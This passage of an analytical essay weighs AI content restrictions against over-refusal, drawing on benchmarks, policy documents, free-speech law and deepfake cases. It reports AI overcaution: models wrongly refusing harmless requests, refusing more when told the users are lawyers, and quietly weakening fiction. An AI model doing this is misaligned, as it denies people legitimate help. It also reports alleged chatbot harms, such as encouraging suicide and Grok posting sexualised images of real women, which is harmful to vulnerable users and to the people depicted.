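Recent models do well on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic over-refusal tests leave very little room for improvement. Models do worse on harder or less familiar tests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that listen to audio, and Google's older Gemini 2.5 wrongly refused 66.2 per cent of the harmless requests on average, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 per cent. The models refused less when the researchers also described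 the background in writing. These tests use requests chosen to sound suspicious, so the rates don't measure how often a model refuses an ordinary user.

Context that suggests a request is legitimate can also make a model more likely to refuse it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models that organisations run on their own computers refused more often when told they were working for criminal lawyers. They should have refused less, because criminal lawyers have ordinary reasons to ask about stabbings and are less likely to be malicious. The paper cites a similar result from cybersecurity, where models refused more often when users said they had authorisation. Mentioning crime or hacking seems to make a refusal more likely, even when the context makes misuse less likely.

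These tests barely record cases where a fiction writer gets a scene too mild to use. Suppose a novelist asks for a terrifying murder and gets a tasteful one in which the victim dies offstage. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* counts a reply as a refusal only if two judges both label it one, and they probably wouldn't here. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues say they don't want Claude to refuse to engage with fiction, or to provide a watered-down version without saying so. To find out how often novelists get unusable scenes, researchers would have to ask working novelists which scenes they could use. The inequality already favours writing the scene if it contains no working method, because *u* is then close to zero and even a small benefit is enough.

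Over-refusal can change whether a company should refuse a type of request. In the case of useful help with an ordinary crime, refusing prevented $10 of harm at a cost of about $5. Suppose training the model to refuse these requests also makes it refuse two harmless ones for each one it was meant to refuse, and answering each harmless request would have been worth $5. The cost rises to about $15, more than the harm prevented, so the company should answer unless it can train the model more precisely.

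### Transforming text the user already has

The 2025 Model Spec's exception for text the user has already provided is based on marginal risk. It lets the model translate, summarise, reformat or correct the grammar of restricted or sensitive material. OpenAI reasons that users who already have the text gain little from such help and could often get it from simpler tools. OpenAI also sees some benefit in allowing it, since it mentions honest uses such as content moderation.

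The limits on the exception follow from the same reasoning. The model may not fill in missing steps, correct harmful instructions or fetch a document from a link, because each of these would give the user something they did not already have. For example, correcting a mistake in a bomb recipe would make it much more dangerous.

Transforming a text can make it easier to misuse, though, even when the user already has it. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. A fraudster with the directory could already ring everyone in it, but the spreadsheet makes it easier to call thousands of them automatically. The exception is still reasonable here because ordinary software can do the same conversion, but that defence fails for any transformation that only an advanced model can do well.

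### Imagining everyone who might ask

Anthropic's exercise of imagining a thousand people sending the same message is a way to estimate *m*. Askell and colleagues explain that Claude's choices are more like policies than individual decisions, because many people with different purposes send Claude similar requests.

Refusing can be right even if only one requester in a million is malicious, as with the weapon that could kill a city. If the answer is worth $5 to each of the other requesters, the inequality also supports refusing whenever *u* × *L* exceeds about $5 million. But Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should do some tasks even if most requesters mean harm. For example, nearly everyone who asks how to sneak a sandwich into a cinema may intend to do it, but the cinema loses only a snack sale.

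The exercise also affects how Claude should refuse. If 999 out of 1,000 people are asking innocently, Claude can decline without suggesting that the person asking is a criminal. Claude also has to count what those 999 people lose, because Askell and colleagues say that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

The imagined crowd is only a guess, however, and the real one changes when a policy changes, since people with bad intentions will share any wording that works. Anthropic can check Claude's guesses against its records of misuse, but those records leave out everyone it failed to catch.

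### When nobody knows the numbers

A company will have to guess most of its figures, and the table shows that a tenfold error in *u* can reverse the result. But rough guesses are often enough. Suppose the company estimates that an answer about chemistry homework adds a thousandth of a cent of expected harm and is worth $5 to an honest student. Even if the harm is a hundred thousand times greater, it comes to only $1, and the company should still answer. If the result changes within the plausible range of the figures, the company should admit that it can't settle the question with them.

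The baseline can be as uncertain as the harm. A pilot test reported in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" models, open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse. A closed model's refusal prevents little if a terrorist can get equally good help from one of these, but it may prevent a great deal if the altered model is much less capable. The company therefore has to compare what the models can do as well as whether they refuse.

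### Catastrophes

The inequality can prove too much when the possible loss is very large. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss of eight billion lives comes to $80 quadrillion. If someone claims that an algebra lesson has one chance in a quadrillion of helping to cause human extinction, the expected harm is $80, and the inequality would imply that we should stop teaching algebra to avoid it.

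The lesson could also help someone prevent extinction, and we have no reason to think that less likely than helping someone cause it. With a protocol for a deadly virus, we do have a reason to think harm is the more likely result, because we can describe how an attacker would use it. Anyone who defends a restriction by citing a tiny probability of harm should therefore have to explain how the harm would happen and why the answer makes it more likely.

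The inequality can also underweight catastrophes. It counts one loss of $10 billion the same as ten thousand losses of $1 million, but a society can recover from ten thousand frauds more easily than from a massacre. A company may reasonably give extra weight to irreversible losses, as long as it would accept the same weighting for scientific journals.

### Contributions that add up

Measuring answers one at a time can miss harm from combining them. Suppose a criminal needs ten answers, each useless without the others, and all ten together raise his chance of success by ten percentage points. If one in 1,000 of the people who ask all ten questions is malicious and each success does $1 million of harm, the full set adds an average of $100 of harm per person, while at $5 an answer it gives an honest person only $50 of benefit. A company that tests each answer separately will find no uplift and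 supply all ten, so it needs to assess the set as a whole.

Something similar happens between companies. If five models can give the same dangerous answer, each developer can truthfully say that making only its own model refuse would change nothing, even though an attack might be prevented if all five refused. Moonshot can point to DeepSeek's score, and the next developer can point to both. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each increase every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, and it is hard to believe that none of them does anything wrong.

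Developers can therefore ask what would happen if they all adopted the same restriction, as well as what their own refusal would achieve. That does not justify every restriction, because once a capable model is free to download, developers still deciding whether to adopt the restriction can't withdraw that model.

### Rights

Some people will object to the whole procedure. Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that they normally override the argument that society would be better off ignoring them. On this view, people keep their right to private correspondence even in a year when criminals send more messages. In *Stevens*, the US Supreme Court similarly refused to weigh the value of speech against its harm.

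Rights protect victims from these cost-benefit calculations as well. Suppose a million people would each pay $5 to read a singer's stolen medical records, and publication would cost her $1 million. The benefit is five times the loss, but a model still shouldn't provide the records.

The objection is strongest against governments, because they can punish people for speaking. A customer has no general right to make a company write something for him, so the company can use the inequality to choose among answers that violate nobody's rights. Someone who defends a restriction by predicting misuse has little basis for rejecting the numbers altogether, because his argument is already about consequences.

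## Checking whether AI output differs in a way that matters

Defenders of a restriction often answer an unwelcome comparison by saying that AI is different. They are right, since a chatbot differs from a chemistry textbook in thousands of ways, but most of those ways have nothing to do with poisoning anyone. A proposed difference defeats a comparison only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

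1. Is the difference true?
2. Does it bear on the harm that the rationale mentions?
3. Does the defender apply it consistently to other cases?

Suppose a company won't let its model explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, in case someone poisons a relative. A critic points out that anyone can look this up in a library. A defender of the restriction might reply that libraries don't stock such books, which is false, or that a model uses more electricity than a book, which is true but has no bearing on poisoning. Or he might say that models are new and nobody knows what they will lead to. That does bear on the harm, but if he would let people use a new messaging app before its effects are known, novelty isn't his real reason.

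A difference that matters for one rationale may not matter for another, so the critic has to ask the questions again for each new rationale.

### Creating content and carrying it

Defenders can respond to the encryption comparison by saying that a model writes something, while a messaging service only delivers what its users wrote. This is true of most requests.

Whether it matters that a model writes its output, while an encrypted app only carries what its users write, depends on the rationale for the restriction. If the company refuses to explain how to remove location data from a photograph because the police might lose evidence, authorship makes no difference. Police also lose evidence when they can't read a suspect's encrypted messages, even though the suspect wrote them. If the rationale is downstream misuse, the difference can matter a great deal. A poisoner who doesn't know the right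 dose can't learn it from an encrypted app unless he finds someone who knows it, but a model might tell him.

Most people already treat creating content differently from delivering it. They blame a ghostwriter who knowingly drafts a blackmail letter more than the postman who delivers it. But chemistry textbook writers and crime novelists also create content, so a defender who relies on this difference answers the comparison with encryption but still has to answer the comparison with books.

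Microsoft Word falls in between. In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) describe a libertarian view, which they don't share, that people can draft radical pamphlets in Word and nobody expects Microsoft to check every document. The defender can answer that Word doesn't supply the pamphlet's arguments. That answer works when a user asks a model to write the pamphlet from scratch, but not when he pastes in his own and asks the model to fix the spelling.

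### Scale, adaptation and coaching

A model can also do things that no book can. It can write a million different letters overnight, adjust an explanation to what a reader already knows, and work out why the reader's experiment failed. A defender of a restriction may need only one of these separate differences.

Scale matters for fraud and propaganda, where the harm grows with the number of people who receive a convincing message. It matters much less when someone asks a single question about poison. A bestselling textbook also reaches many people, so the relevant feature is how easily AI can produce different messages, not how many people it reaches. Anyone who defends a restriction on that ground should also object to advertising software that does the same without a language model.

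Coaching is relevant when people fail for lack of someone to correct their mistakes. Uplift trials can test whether they do, and so far models have helped novices much more with planning on a computer than with laboratory work. To be consistent, the defender must apply the same standard to human tutors, as most people would. They would be horrified by a tutor who coached a stranger through making nerve gas, but pleased with one who coached him through his chemistry homework. Coaching therefore makes help with a dangerous task worse, but it doesn't make a whole subject dangerous. It also makes the model more useful to honest students, so a defender who counts the added harm must also count that benefit.

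None of this applies when a model writes a short, finished output, such as one paragraph about toxic plants that could have come from a gardening book, because the model hasn't coached anyone.

Interaction can even be a reason for allowing more, because a company can stop its model halfway through a conversation and close the account if the user turns out to be dangerous. A publisher can't take back a chapter from a dangerous reader. The company loses this control once people can download the model and run it themselves.

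### No human speaker

A novelist who writes a murder scene is a speaker with a right to free speech, but Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that nobody with that right is speaking when a model writes one.

He rules out each possible speaker in turn. Developers train a model to be able to generate almost any text, so most of its output concerns things they know nothing about, and they would reject much of it. They are no more the speakers of that output than parents are the speakers of whatever their children say. Users aren't the speakers either, because they ask questions to get answers they don't already have. The model itself has no constitutional rights. A corporation has speech rights only because the people behind it do, so if none of them is speaking, the company can't claim the output as its own speech.

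Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, had already argued for First Amendment protection for AI output. They think developers may have a claim because developers choose the training data and reward some answers over others, much as a newspaper's owner hires reporters. But they admit this argument "may prove too much". Companies also influence what they say by firing people and making business decisions that leave more money for speech, and the First Amendment can't protect all of that.

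Volokh and colleagues rely more heavily on the rights of people who read the output. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, not those of the foreign governments that sent the material. Living Americans likewise have a protected interest in reading Machiavelli, even though dead people have no constitutional rights. Volokh and colleagues conclude that a reader's right to receive ideas doesn't depend on whether the source has rights. They add that people use models to produce their own speech, as they use cameras, and that this deserves protection too.

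A listeners' right requires something worth hearing, but it doesn't require a speaker. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) objects that a tree doesn't become a speaker when someone hears it fall in a forest. That is true, but it doesn't count against a listeners' right to AI output, because an AI's explanation of a tax bill is worth hearing in a way that the crash of a tree is not.

Salib agrees that listeners have rights but disputes how strong they are. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal of a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. Salib infers that a legitimate and genuine reason is enough to override a right only to listen. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court likewise let California stop journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face. Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing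 dissidents to identify themselves.

His reading of *Lamont* is strained, given what the Court relied on. His other two cases involve the border and prisons, where judges tend to defer to officials, so they may not show much about an adult reading at home. But the example of dead authors also supports Volokh and colleagues less than it seems to, because a living publisher usually chooses to print Machiavelli, while nobody at an AI company chooses a particular answer.

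The lack of a human speaker is a poor reply to the charge of proving too much because it does badly on the second question. It is mostly true that no human speaks, but a working recipe for nerve gas is just as deadly whether a person or an AI wrote it. The lack of a speaker affects who can object to a restriction and how good a reason the government needs, but it doesn't improve a bad reason. Even Salib says that regulators should not forbid outputs about chemistry in general.

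It is also awkward to apply consistently. A Belgian chemist writing from Brussels has no First Amendment rights, so on Salib's account Congress could apparently stop Americans from reading her website for any legitimate and genuine reason. He seems willing to accept much of this, although he doubts the government could single out a viewpoint. Many people who want to restrict AI models would not accept it.

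Other versions of the argument have a similar problem. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed test of "speech certainty", under which words count as speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. A poet who draws words from a hat and reads each one aloud as she draws it would fail that test, but few people would let the police stop her performance.

### *Garcia* and the courts

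American courts have barely begun to answer the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered a suit by Megan Garcia, whose fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. The companies she sued asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

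Judge Anne Conway agreed that Character Technologies could defend its users' rights. But the users had a right only if the output was speech, and at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. The companies had compared their chatbots with characters in video games and with people on social media. She replied that they hadn't explained *how* the chatbots resembled those things, which was what mattered. The Supreme Court had protected games in *Brown* because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot.

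A critic who compares AI output with fiction must give the same explanation, which isn't hard here because chatbots that play characters also use dialogue and often plot. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) says Conway reached her conclusion "in the teeth of law and logic", and the free-speech organisation FIRE calls her analysis cursory. Both groups campaign for broad protection of speech. Their complaint about her reasoning is fair, but she left the question open, so it would be wrong to cite *Garcia* as a ruling that AI output is not speech.

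No appeals court will review her decision. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported in January that the companies had agreed to settle with Garcia and with parents in three other states. The question was still open in October 2026. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a suit by a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit.

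### Products and vulnerable users

Garcia also argued that the app was a defective product, and this may be a more useful difference than the absence of a speaker. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas as products, which is one reason suits over violent films and games have failed. Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed only to the extent that they concerned defects in the app. Garcia had complained, for example, that the app didn't check users' ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human hesitation.

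State governments now make similar complaints about OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits against the company. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but share lawyers and large identical passages, so the suits are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones.

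Florida sued in June. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks other plaintiffs will probably model their suits on Florida's, whether or not it succeeds.

Part of the states' case can be addressed without restricting content, because a company that falsely calls its product safe can stop making that claim. The rest depends on whether a chatbot can harm a vulnerable user in a way that a book can't.

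Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself for love, reportedly inspired imitators, and the authorities in Leipzig banned it. A rule against anything that might lead a vulnerable person to suicide would also apply to *Werther*. But Goethe couldn't know who was reading, and his book couldn't reply to them. A chatbot receives messages from a particular user, who may say he is fourteen and in despair, and it can answer him well or badly. If this happens as the states allege, the difference is real and bears directly on the harm. We draw the same distinction elsewhere, since we expect more of a teacher a pupil confides in than of a novelist the pupil reads.

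It supports checking users' ages and training a model to respond carefully to someone in distress, but not refusing to help a novelist with a scene like the end of *Werther*. It also doesn't help much in the Florida State case, where the victims weren't users. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, so that dispute is partly about knowledge, as *Taamneh* was.

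People who oppose liability also have to be consistent. JURIST quotes law professor John McGinnis, who argues against strict liability for AI, meaning liability without proof of fault. He says courts can't know enough to weigh all its consequences and might discourage valuable systems. Courts know just as little about the full consequences of strict liability for defective cars. Unless he would abolish strict liability for cars too, he needs to show why AI is different.

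### When a company refuses and others don't

A defender may say that a company's refusal isn't censorship, because anyone it turns away can go elsewhere. The law gives this some support. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting the power of large social-media companies to remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws might cover. But the majority explained that a company expresses something when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, so a state needs a special justification to interfere.

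*Moody* suggests that a state would have trouble forcing OpenAI to let its models write campaign leaflets, but it may not protect every refusal. Justice Barrett, whom Conway quotes in *Garcia*, asked whether a human has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts are hateful. A refusal that follows a written rule looks like an editor's choice, unlike an accidental refusal.

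A defender who has already argued that nobody speaks through a model has to explain why the company is expressing itself when its model refuses but not when it answers. He can say that people choose the rule against campaign leaflets, while nobody chooses the wording of an answer. That is reasonable as long as people did choose the rule.

*Moody* is about whether a state may override a company's choice, not whether the company had a good reason for it. Users' freedom to go elsewhere isn't such a reason either, because it affects how much the restriction burdens them, not how much harm the output would do. Besides, if one messaging company dropped encryption, its customers could go elsewhere too. A critic should therefore compare a company's refusal with another company's decision, such as a publisher declining a novel, and compare government bans only with other government bans.

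How much a refusal burdens the user depends on the alternatives. We don't let every business tell people to go elsewhere. For example, a telephone company may not cut off callers because it dislikes their politics, partly because people have often had no other way to make a call.

Ball and Hackemann worry that AI is heading the same way. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the leading models, and newcomers face enormous costs. A company that wants to sell in a country with strict censorship may find it cheaper to apply that country's rules to everyone than to train a separate model. A few firms could then narrow what people everywhere can easily find out or write without breaking any law.

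Ball and Hackemann also show that the methods for making models safe, such as filtering training data and rewarding refusals, work equally well for censors. According to reports they cite, China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can do something similar. They describe how Elon Musk had his company's model, Grok, changed to fit his own politics.

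They conclude that researchers should continue working on these methods, because models without safeguards would also do serious harm. If they had concluded that researchers should abandon the methods because a censor could use them, their argument would itself prove too much, since it would also apply to spam filters and library catalogues.

They propose that companies show independent auditors their rules and training methods, and that researchers build tests for suppressed information and political bias that work without the company's cooperation and cover many countries. They also want governments to keep any one firm or country from dominating, and users to learn that models may withhold things. Someone who defends a restriction by saying that people can go elsewhere could use such tests to show that another capable model answers the requests the restricted one refuses. This would often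 be possible for political questions, since tests by The Future of Free Speech found large differences between developers, but it would be harder for requests that nearly all developers refuse.

He also can't argue that refusals prevent crimes because every major company refuses, and then argue that refusals do little harm to honest people because another company will help them.

### Telling a real difference from an excuse

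The table shows how far each difference helps a defender against the comparisons with encryption and with books, including fiction.

| Difference | Against encryption | Against books and fiction |
|---|---|---|
| A model creates content | Helps with misuse, but not with enforcement burden | No help, since authors create content too |
| A model mass-produces tailored messages | Helps with fraud and propaganda | Helps with fraud and propaganda |
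| A model coaches | Helps if the user needs teaching | Helps with dangerous tasks, but not with finished stories |
| No human speaks | May weaken the legal right, but doesn't affect the harm | The same |
| A chatbot can harm a vulnerable user | Helps if the harm comes from the conversation | Helps with replies to someone in distress, but not with an adult's request for a story |
| Others remain free to supply it | No help against one company dropping encryption | No help against one publisher declining a novel |

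None of these differences does much to weaken the comparison with limits on police searches, because that comparison tests only whether losing evidence is a good enough reason for a restriction.

An ad hoc difference is one that a defender adopts only to escape a comparison. The simplest way to expose it is to remove the difference and see whether he changes his mind. If he objects that a model coaches people, we can ask whether he would allow one that gives a single answer and takes no follow-up questions. If he objects to its scale, we can ask about a model that serves ten people a day. A defender who would still refuse in both cases was relying on something else, and should say what it is.

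Another sign is that the difference he cites changes with each comparison. He says that encryption only carries messages, then that a textbook can't answer questions, then that a human tutor has a right to speak. Each may be true, and together they may describe a real worry about a tool that teaches anyone anything at almost no cost. But he should be able to state that worry as one principle and apply it to encryption, textbooks and tutors.

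## Two complete tests: sexual deepfakes and election deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they never did. Legislators have restricted sexual deepfakes, which make people appear naked or having sex, and election deepfakes, which make politicians appear to say something damaging. The usual reason for restricting sexual deepfakes would not justify restricting fiction, privacy or encryption, but the usual reason for restricting election deepfakes would also justify restricting satire.

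### Grok and the law on sexual deepfakes

In late December 2025, X users found that xAI's Grok would edit almost any photograph. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. In *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate covers all sexualised images, so it doesn't show how many depicted real people without their consent. xAI restricted the feature in January.

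Britain had already made it a crime to share a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. In February 2026 it also became a crime to create such an image or ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission both opened investigations of X in January 2026. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing fakes that show someone in sexually explicit activities, if publishing them is likely to cause serious harm. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that an agreement of 7 May 2026 to amend the EU's AI Act includes a similar measure.

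The main American law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. As Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, it prohibits "knowingly publishing" intimate images without consent, whether they are authentic or synthetic. If the image is a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

- a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real one;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed in public what it shows;
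- it is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it.

The maximum sentence for publishing a fake of an adult is two years. Threatening to publish one is also a crime. The Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct, which would exclude many of Grok's bikini pictures.

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Ohio, who had sent women harassing messages containing real and AI-generated nude images of them. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge sentenced him to fifteen years in prison. Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026) reports that he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. His sentence is therefore a poor guide to the usual penalty under the Act.

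### Testing the ban on publishing sexual deepfakes

Supporters of the ban say that a sexual deepfake harms a real person who did not consent to it. A woman whose colleagues have seen a convincing fake of her naked has lost some control over who sees her in that way, and she may lose friends or work as well. The publisher has also wronged her, so this is harm in Feinberg's full sense. Written without mentioning AI, the argument is:

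1. Nobody should publish a sexual depiction of a real, identifiable person without that person's consent.
2. This deepfake is a sexual depiction of a real woman who did not consent.
3. So nobody should publish it.

This principle doesn't restrict most fiction, because invented characters can't be harmed. It doesn't restrict encryption either. A man who sends a deepfake to his friends through an encrypted app has done something wrong, but the company that carries the message has not published anything and cannot see what he sent. Encryption also helps protect intimate photographs that people share willingly.

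Privacy supports the rationale. People who object to hidden cameras in changing rooms, or to a man posting his former girlfriend's private photographs, already think that a woman should decide who sees her naked. It would be strange to protect her from a leaked photograph but not from a fake that her colleagues cannot tell from a real one.

Written fiction about real people is much harder. Curtis Sittenfeld's novel *Rodham* (2020) has sex scenes between the young Hillary Rodham and Bill Clinton. The parallel argument is:

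1. Nobody should publish a sexual depiction of a real, identifiable person without that person's consent.
2. *Rodham* is partly a sexual depiction of Hillary Clinton, who did not consent.
3. So nobody should publish *Rodham*.

Most people who want to ban sexual deepfakes would reject this conclusion, and so would American courts. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. Falwell won damages for emotional distress, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). It held that a public figure cannot recover such damages for a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher made knowingly or recklessly. The jury had found that nobody could reasonably take the parody as fact. Chief Justice Rehnquist also argued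 that Falwell's argument proved too much, since it would expose political cartoonists to damages for hurting their subjects' feelings.

The defender can narrow the first premise to cover only what looks like a real recording. This difference is real, and it bears on the harm, because viewers of a realistic fake see what appears to be the woman's own body, whereas readers of *Rodham* know they are imagining a character. It is also easy to apply consistently. The narrower principle would condemn a fake made by hand in Photoshop, and supporters should accept that result. It would allow Jonathan Yeo's 2007 portrait of George W. Bush, a collage of scraps from pornographic magazines that nobody would mistake for a photograph.

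A realistic picture can humiliate a woman even if all her colleagues know it is false, so a label saying "fake" would not make every deepfake acceptable. The defender should therefore cite exposure as a harm as well as deception, and admit that the difference between pictures and text is one of degree. An explicit story about a named schoolteacher, sent to her pupils' parents, might hurt her more than a labelled picture that few people see. The best way to deal with that story is a rule against harassment, which would not restrict *Rodham*. An AI company could similarly refuse explicit stories about private individuals while still writing rude satire about politicians.

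The narrower form of the rationale therefore holds, and the Take It Down Act's ban on publication fits it well because the Act covers only fakes that look authentic.

### Creating an image without sharing it

Britain's creation offence needs further support. A man who draws his neighbour naked in a notebook and shows nobody has also made a sexual depiction without consent, but few people would want the police to arrest him. Defenders of the offence can answer that a realistic computer file is easy to copy and likely to do much more damage if it gets out. This downstream-misuse rationale is stronger than most, because people have little legitimate use for a realistic naked picture of someone who has not consented.

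The defender may instead compare the creator with a voyeur who never shows anyone his recordings. We rightly punish the voyeur, but he sees his victim's actual body, whereas the creator sees only software's estimate of it. The comparison gives the offence some support but doesn't settle whether it is justified.

A company can justify refusing such requests more easily than a state can justify punishing the people who make them. The company supplies the picture and cannot tell who will post it, and honest users lose almost nothing when it refuses. Refusal was even easier to justify in Grok's case because Grok was posting the results in public.

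Minnesota has gone further by acting against the tools. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) explains that the state's law forbids website operators and software developers from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. An appeals court has suspended the law at xAI's request while the company challenges it, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The court gave no reasons for its 2 October order. xAI does not dispute that Minnesota has an interest in curbing these images, so the argument is mainly about how much the law covers.

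Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks the new law covers far too much. He compares it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. That law applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent, and it exempted medicine, journalism, education and other purposes. If the new law applies even when an adult asks for a nude picture of herself, harm to someone who did not consent cannot explain it. That rationale would support a narrower law with an exception for consent.

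### Testing the removal duty

The Take It Down Act also requires platforms to remove images, and this duty needs its own test. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) explains that a platform must remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the duty applies to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content.

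The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced the duty since 19 May 2026 and can seek $53,088 for each violation. It has warned twelve companies that offer "nudify" tools that they appeared to lack a process for requesting removal. It did not say that offering the tools was itself illegal under the Act. In September it was inviting complaints about platforms that had left images up for more than 48 hours.

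The rationale for the publication ban also supports fast removal, because a fake can reach thousands of people while its victim waits. But platforms must act on reports, which may be false. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argue that platforms will remove lawful material to be safe. Trump gave them reason to worry in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too, saying that nobody was treated worse online. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against intimate-image abuse and supported a criminal ban, objected to the removal provision.

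The penalties explain why critics expect over-removal. Suppose a platform thinks a complaint has only a 1 per cent chance of being valid. If the FTC penalised every mistake, leaving the post up would carry an expected penalty of about $531, far more than an ordinary post earns. The Act also protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith. A cautious platform would therefore remove the post even though it is probably lawful.

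If a report were always enough reason for removal, a mayor could have any embarrassing photograph removed by reporting it. Defenders of the Take It Down Act can answer that it requires a signed request and a statement of good faith. American copyright law has similar requirements, but it also lets the person who posted the material contest its removal and makes people who knowingly file false notices liable for damages. The Act has neither safeguard, and anyone who thinks copyright law needs them should want them in the Act too.

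The Act exempts email but not encrypted messaging, and it is unclear whether private messages count as a forum for user-generated content. The National Law Review reports that the FTC suggests platforms compute a digital fingerprint, or hash, of images they remove and block new uploads that match. An end-to-end encrypted service can't do this without scanning pictures on users' phones or weakening its encryption for everyone.

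The reason for fast removal is sound, but the rule should be narrower. Congress could limit it to material the platform can see, penalise knowingly false reports and let users appeal. A victim could still get a public fake removed within two days.

### California's laws on election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers, Kohls labelled the video as parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video. That September he signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

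One of the laws, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove political deepfakes that users reported close to an election. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025. He relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post, so his decision is not evidence for or against California's reason for the law. California appealed in September 2025.

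AB 2839 applied to the people who spread deepfakes. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, it prohibited knowingly distributing certain deceptive election material, with malice, in the 120 days before an election and sometimes for 60 days afterwards. The ban covered realistic fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, or to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received one could sue. Satire was exempt if it carried a disclaimer.

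Judge Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but held that the law was not the least restrictive way to do so. The required disclaimer was so large that it would often fill the whole screen, and he wrote that it "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. A video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and alienate everyone else, so nobody could say whether it harmed her chances. California's own lawyer would not take a position on whether the law covered the Harris video. The order bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls and the other named plaintiffs, but not against anyone else.

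### Testing "it may mislead voters"

The simplest argument for restricting election deepfakes is:

1. Governments should forbid anything that may mislead voters.
2. This deepfake may mislead voters.
3. So governments should forbid it.

Satire is the obvious comparison. In 2008 the comedian Tina Fey, playing the vice-presidential candidate Sarah Palin on television, said that she could see Russia from her house. Many people came to believe that Palin had said it. The parallel argument is:

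1. Governments should forbid anything that may mislead voters.
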